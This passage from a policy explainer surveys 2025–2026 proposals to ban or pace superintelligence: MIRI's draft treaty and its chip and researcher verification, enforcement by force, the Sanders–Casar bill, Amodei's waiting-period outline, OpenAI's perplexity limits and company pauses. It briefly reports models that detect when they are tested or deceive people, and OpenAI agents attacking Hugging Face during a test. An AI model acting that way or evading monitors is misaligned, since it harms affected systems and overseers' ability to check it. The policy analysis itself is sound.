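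Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, ten years at 10% effort would bring about as much progress as one year does now, and governments would have time to adjust the limits. The guess doesn't cover better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains. Scher notes that improvements in data are hard to define, and that methods for checking which data a model was trained on still need work.

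### Finding the chips

Advanced AI chips are a good chokepoint because few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Two or three firms dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Taiwan could be a diplomatic problem, but it already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement.

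Existing chips are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The researchers' plan begins with the largest clusters.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to perform 10^24 operations, on the authors' assumptions | When the plan would have it monitored | Chance of finding it if hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
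| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very good |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Probably good |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Poor |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Poorer still |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run, so the plan has almost no slack. It depends most on luck with clusters of about a thousand chips, which are fast enough to matter but may be missed because they are small.

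Electricity use can help inspectors find the largest sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines, substations and waste heat. A thousand need only 0.7 megawatts, which is unremarkable for an industrial building. To find clusters of that size, inspectors would depend more on sales records, compulsory registration and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. Governments already have all these tools, but they have never used them to find nearly every cluster in the world.

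### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether its chips are running an existing model, which is allowed, or training a new one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the options. Inspectors could start visiting sites, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most of the other methods need years of development.

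One method is to classify what a chip is doing from external measurements, such as its power consumption. This is unlikely to work against a government that wants to disguise what its chips are doing, although it might if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Limiting the connections between chips is more promising, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users does. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to one another but an outside link that can carry text and is too slow for the group to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment, and MIRI published a further study of it in July 2026.

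Operators could also keep a log of everything their chips did, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work to check the log. The inspectors would need a data centre that both countries trusted with their secrets, which would be difficult to create. A fourth approach puts tamper-proof monitoring devices on the chips. Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop devices that could resist a capable government.

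Researchers were still designing such systems in 2026. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed attaching a recorder to every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The recorder would store a hash, which is a short code calculated from the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it produced the same hash. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from June, described a system that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres, but also asked whether other researchers agreed on what the system should achieve.

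None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. When a reader made this point in the online exchange *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the designer of one system agreed that it was a very important problem and said the solutions were more political than technical.

The draft would require operators to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check. This is a sensible way to prevent cheating, but if governments signed before the technology for checking chips was ready, the rule might also shut down commercial services that millions of people use. The paper's list of costs does not include this.

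Inspectors could also test finished models, since an unexplained improvement would suggest forbidden research or training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes test results among the claims a verification system might cover. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that AI is still improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it, and some models now detect when they are being tested. Test results could therefore justify an investigation but not prove compliance.

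### Checking what people are working on

To enforce restrictions on research, inspectors have to watch people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate for everyone relevant. The draft would have officials interview these researchers and track where they work, and it would place auditors in some organizations. A friendlier precedent is an international centre, founded in 1994, that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

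Scher lists 28 methods for enforcing the restrictions. Whistleblowing, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could begin at once, and he expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects. The American securities regulator encourages informants by giving them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum might have helped the staff of Biopreparat, though they would still have had to get out of the Soviet Union.

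For organizations that declare themselves, Scher prefers automatic checks. To protect trade secrets, an AI program could read a company's code and alert an inspector only if it found a forbidden training method. Similar programs already look for bugs. But inspectors would have to make sure that the program checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The weakest methods on the list are lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable, and signed statements from employees, which would not stop a competent cheat.

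Enforcement becomes harder as AI systems take over the research. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any treaty takes effect. They are easy to copy and hard to detect, and a project that relied on them would have fewer people who might reveal it.

The 2025 draft assumed that running existing models could not do much to advance AI. That was reasonable at the time, but Scher's own forecast suggests it will not stay true for long. Inspectors would then have to check what people ask AI to do as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would be more invasive, and cited it as a reason to halt early. Signing the 2025 text several years late would also give a government much less protection.

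### Secret projects and spreading hardware

The most obvious objection is that a government could sign the treaty and continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Scher and colleagues answer that a large project needs chips, electricity and many skilled people, so a determined intelligence service would probably notice it. They also argue that a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat. This is true of leaders who think superintelligence would kill them too, but a leader who trusted his own engineers to control it might see the treaty as a chance to get ahead.

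The longer the halt lasts, the more likely it is that some government will start a secret project. The treaty would therefore have to catch projects early, but its inspection procedure has a serious flaw. A country would have to admit surprise inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council had first approved the inspection by consensus. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The Security Council veto creates the same problem for biological weapons.

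The draft partly makes up for this by giving both governments all the data that inspectors collect and encouraging them to use their own intelligence services. Scher discusses two better procedures in his 2026 paper. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could issue search warrants, or the treaty could copy the surprise inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a country has no right to refuse.

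Hardware could also spread beyond the inspectors' reach. If developers learn to train one model across many small data centres, finding the large ones will no longer be enough. Scher and Thiergart considered this a core difficulty, and MIRI returned to it in April 2026 with a study of illicit distributed training. The draft restricts research on such methods and lets the Council limit how many chips the world makes each year. The drafters also considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to respond. They decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use. That decision makes the treaty less safe, because a government that seized its own monitored data centres could begin a banned run almost immediately.

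### Surveillance and concentrated power

Governments could easily abuse powers to interview researchers, monitor their computers and review their work before publication. Scher acknowledges that officials might use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers some methods, such as whistleblowing, much less dangerous than others.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, and others would have few ways to stop them. This argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely and fairly near. To anyone who doubts that, the treaty imposes a definite loss of liberty to protect against a speculative danger, as critics said of Bostrom's worldwide policing. The draft is considerably narrower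 than Bostrom's extreme case, though, because AI still depends on scarce chips and a limited number of experts.

The treaty would also concentrate power in a few states. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them, and at first it would consist of two countries. A Brazilian or Indian developer would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors for a run that either government might want to block for commercial reasons. The stated reasons for keeping the Council small are that it could act faster and that it reflects who leads in AI. That may be realistic, but it gives other countries a reason not to join.

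### Enforcing a halt by force

Under the draft treaty, any member with "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage or bomb the project. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. It would not need the Council's approval, but the Council would review the attack afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could presumably each block a finding against themselves. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

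The authors argue that governments facing extinction would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and that clear rules would make the threat of force more effective and abuse less likely. Their precedents include the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iranian centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran. These show that governments will use force to stop a weapons programme, but not that it works well. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the strikes, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq was based on a false suspicion that it had weapons of mass destruction.

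An attack on a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. Suppose it carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, and the attacker considered such a war half as bad as human extinction. The attack would make sense only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. No inspector could estimate the danger from a suspicious data centre that precisely. The threat of attack is also weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. A member that withdraws would have to give a year's notice and surrender its AI chips, but nobody could force the United States or China to comply. The draft mentions a possible remedy that would let each government permanently disable the other's chips remotely. Neither is likely to accept that while its economy depends on those chips.

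### Chips and uranium

The draft treaty borrows much of its content from nuclear treaties, and in some ways chips are easier to control than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, while only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines for making chips. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, so a hidden stock loses much of its value, whereas enriched uranium remains usable in a bomb for longer than any treaty is likely to last.

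In other ways, chips are harder to control than uranium. Uranium is radioactive, and inspectors can learn from a sample what has been done with it, but a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as after a permitted one. A training run also produces a file that anyone can copy, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

The nuclear rules can also tolerate some failure. Civilization has survived the spread of nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not think it would survive a single superintelligence built too early. Nuclear inspectors' thresholds also stay roughly stable, because physics limits how much uranium better bomb designs can save. Nobody expects the amount needed to fall 27-fold in three years.

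## Bans, pauses and limits on AI proposed in 2025 and 2026

No government has adopted MIRI's draft treaty. But in September 2026 legislators in London and Washington introduced bills against superintelligence, and by the end of November Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were asking for common restrictions on their industry. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

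| Proposal | What it would forbid | Until when | Who would decide | What would happen to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and the public strongly supports it | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, AI with certain "precursor" traits and, for a time, other advanced AI development | No end to the ban; the pause ends when a new department has written safety rules | Congress and the new department | Criminal penalties |
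| Amodei's outline for a law, November 2026 | Using a much more capable model too soon to build its successors; passing capability thresholds without better safeguards | 60 to 90 days or longer; until safeguards improve | A government agency | The government could block training or release |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Passing agreed capability limits | Developers show that their safeguards are adequate | Not settled | Not settled |

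### Prohibition

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern AI, supported the October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Because the ban would end once these conditions were met, it is a moratorium, but the conditions are hard to meet. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence would be developed safely before anyone had one to test, whereas the biologists who relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA had years of evidence about their bacteria. The statement also left open how to measure public support and who would lift the ban.

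A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quoted the statement in March. The draft would have stopped construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The rule would have been simple to check because inspectors can easily see a large building site, but companies could have kept training models in their existing data centres.

The two September bills were aimed at superintelligence itself. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the British one on 8 September. Backbenchers' bills seldom become law in Britain without government support.

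Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the American bill. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the regulator would be a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

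Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compares the bill's penalties, reportedly up to 20 years in prison, to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The bill's reported compute threshold is 10^25 training operations, which is ten times the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty but a fiftieth of the estimated compute for the largest training runs of 2025. Like any such threshold, it would become less strict as algorithms improved.

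### AI that the American bill may already cover

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second sets a much lower bar than most definitions of superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue that a current model that translates, programs and passes law exams already meets it.

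The bill would also ban systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it says "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and others include deceiving people and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

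The ban on precursor traits would outlast the pause, which the sponsors could defend as a deliberate stop to today's most advanced systems. A model that the new department found safe would presumably still be illegal if it could deceive people. The word "possess" could also cover a researcher who keeps a deceptive model to learn how to detect deception. Casar probably intends something narrower than the text, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

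A ban based on a list of traits still has an advantage over a limit on training compute, because developers cannot get around it by using better algorithms. The drafters could keep that advantage by defining how well a system must perform on each trait before the ban applies.

### The case for slowing down

Employees of the AI companies had asked for something milder in July. IFP, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 of them signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes their request for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow AI down but left open when to use it.

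In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it was time to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build better AI, and that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one of at least six months. Models were then so weak that using them to study the dangers of stronger ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can now learn from them. Amodei believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

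He did not want to stop training. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a leading model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
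- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government could block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safeguards had improved to match.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed letting the government block dangerous deployments, and Quartz (2026) reported that violators would pay civil penalties linked to their worldwide revenue. The November outline extends this power to training and internal use. This matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a company's own test. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), companies that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused, and American states could set stricter rules.

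The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts that it would constrain a company that wanted to evade it. A company can write a risk assessment that satisfies the law and reveals little. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outside evaluators some access, but he says neither has given them as much as an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect. Concern about trade secrets also helped to defeat the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

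### How much time a waiting period would buy

Amodei proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He compared the wait to a control rod that keeps the automation of AI research from "accelerating out of control" (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

A simple example shows why a wait might have this effect. Suppose that building the first of ten new AI models takes 12 months and that each model halves the time needed to build the next. The last five would take about three weeks in total. If developers had to wait three months before using each model, and did no research in the meantime, the last five would take almost 16 months. The wait would hardly matter at the start, but it would prevent the rapid progress at the end. In practice, companies would keep working with older models during the wait,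 so the delay would be smaller.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the rule's effect with the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a research group. If the rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, the group's median forecast is that full automation of AI research would come about two months later. AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive three and a half to five months later. These estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland says, but they suggest the proposed wait is much too short to provide the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

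Amodei's fifth element could provide more time, since a threshold can stay in force for as long as the safeguards are inadequate. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no values for the thresholds and left them to an agency. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is adequate, though a cap would not distinguish dangerous research from harmless work.

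Lifland's larger objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the United States has nowhere near that much of a lead over China. Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. So the United States could not spend two years on safety and keep its lead unless China slowed down too. Amodei would try to slow China by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed.

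Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, objects that pacing does not remove the danger. He is right if the extra time produces no reliable method of control, because people would then build the same uncontrollable AI somewhat later. Amodei could answer that his thresholds would then stop further progress. But an agency that applied them strictly would be enforcing a halt of unknown length, which Amodei says is infeasible.

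### OpenAI's argument that alignment is not enough

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that "even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI", something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, so they proposed limiting how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. If they are right, even a safe design that works perfectly doesn't remove the need for a restriction.

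Suppose a government asks such a system to reform its tax law. The system does exactly what the government intends and drafts 40,000 pages of rules that no official can understand. The rules may be excellent, but officials have no good basis for deciding whether to approve them. If earlier proposals worked well, officials will probably approve this one too. They then still have the legal power to decide, but in practice the system makes the decisions.

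One objection is that a perfectly aligned system would explain itself or leave the decision to people, because people want to remain in control. That may be true by definition, but people also want cures and higher incomes, and may not want to wait for an explanation they can follow. A more convincing reply is that they would have no independent way of knowing that the alignment was perfect. This applies to any system that engineers might actually build, because a small error in its aims could remain hidden inside plans that nobody understands.

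Supporters of guaranteed safe AI reply more convincingly that people could check a proof of safety without understanding the plan. But to prove a tax reform safe, somebody would first have to define an acceptable society mathematically, and OpenAI's worry would apply again.

Altman and Brockman's conclusion does not entirely follow from their argument. They would raise the limits as confidence in safety, security and alignment grew, and as human capabilities grew. But if a perfectly aligned system can be beyond control, more confidence in alignment does not justify allowing a more capable one. Better tools for understanding and monitoring AI would justify it, as would more capable people. OpenAI does propose that the test for passing the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor the model.

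The post also says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control. This commits the company to relinquishing the technology if building it would mean losing that control, but OpenAI has not said how anyone would recognize that this was the case.

### Perplexity as a measure

A limit requires a way to measure AI's ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested one on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimate the probability of each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well they predict the tokens that actually follow. If a model gave those *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, then

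log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*.

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. Its log-perplexity is about 0.77, and raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.15. This is equivalent to picking each token at random from slightly more than two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Pachocki reported scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce what he called groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Small differences in score add up over a long text. Assuming natural logarithms, the model at 0.76 gives a typical passage of 100 tokens about 10 billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

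Perplexity has two advantages over existing measures. Models soon get nearly full marks on most tests, but researchers have used perplexity for years and models still have room to improve on it. Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity would still apply if a developer got the same result with fewer chips.

Pachocki himself named four weaknesses. One is that scores from different companies are hard to compare, because companies train and test on different data. His own figures come from internal OpenAI code that outsiders do not have. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first scores 0.80, the second scores 1.00, a gap almost as large as the improvement since GPT-3.5. Evaluators could correct for this by averaging over characters instead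 of tokens, but they would still need a common set of texts that no company had trained on.

A more serious weakness for a safety limit is that perplexity measures pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and misses abilities that developers add later, such as working through a problem in steps. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scores little better on OpenAI's graph than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in those years.

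Pachocki also conceded that perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, so a regulator could not tell from the score whether a model can design a pathogen. Finally, no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 covers 44% of the remaining distance if the minimum is 0.60, but 27% if it is 0.50. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the minimum, so a regulator who did not know the minimum could easily set the limit too late.

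Others have raised similar objections. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said companies' scores were not directly comparable. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which could cover some of the gaps, but those evaluations would still have to detect the dangerous abilities.

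Pachocki proposed a first limit but gave no number or date for it. Companies would not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a better tool than today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The post of 30 November did not settle these questions and, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), also left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. So far OpenAI has proposed only a way to set a limit, so a company could agree to the proposal without changing its plans.

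### What the companies have paused

The companies have also restrained themselves to some extent. OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security incidents. Altman and Brockman wrote that it came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. They complained that OpenAI was making such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards.

Two months later, Anthropic began a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next leading model, postponing it from November to January to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Except for safety work, the company also plans to wait 14 days before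 using a new leading model for research on later ones, a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to require.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and to fix over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. But smaller-scale research continued. Amodei called six weeks a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. Both claims could be right, since a company can lose ground to its competitors without slowing the industry much.

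The financial cost of the six-week delay is unclear. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have considered the delay a serious loss.

Google apparently did not follow, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, says that Anthropic itself released two new models in November, and that Anthropic and OpenAI described their policy as moderating the pace of releases rather than stopping them. Anthropic then paused further general releases of leading models until it could detect misuse better.

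These pauses show that a company will sometimes stop profitable work for safety. They are weak evidence that a whole industry would do the same, because each company set its own timing and conditions for resuming, whereas the biologists of 1974 paused together.

### The political opposition

President Trump prefers voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September. He has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. At the United Nations that month, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. If that is true, the United States has a strong reason not to stop alone. The argument assumes that the winner could control the superintelligence it built, which supporters of a ban dispute.

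Amodei welcomed the accord but said that one company that abandoned its promises could endanger the public. Casar told reporters that letting companies set their own level of risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

Yann LeCun, another founder of modern AI, has compared a ban on superintelligence to banning jet engines early. He has a reasonable point, since engineers learned to make jets safe largely by building and flying them. But a jet crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can study the wreckage before the next design. The comparison fits the AI accidents of 2026, because companies recovered and could learn from them, but it would not fit a first accident that killed everyone.

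Other critics worry about who would hold the power to restrict AI. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also warned that the leading companies could use the rules to keep competitors out. Amodei's outline partly answers this objection by exempting smaller companies, but those that succeeded would eventually become subject to the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but does not trust the industry to design it, especially when the proposal comes from the company he thinks is winning the race.

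When the sponsors announced their bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support in Congress unclear. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban. Casar still wants a ban. He responded to Amodei's November essay by writing that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

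Democrats will then take control of Congress. Casar has suggested starting with a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself without adequate human control, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.
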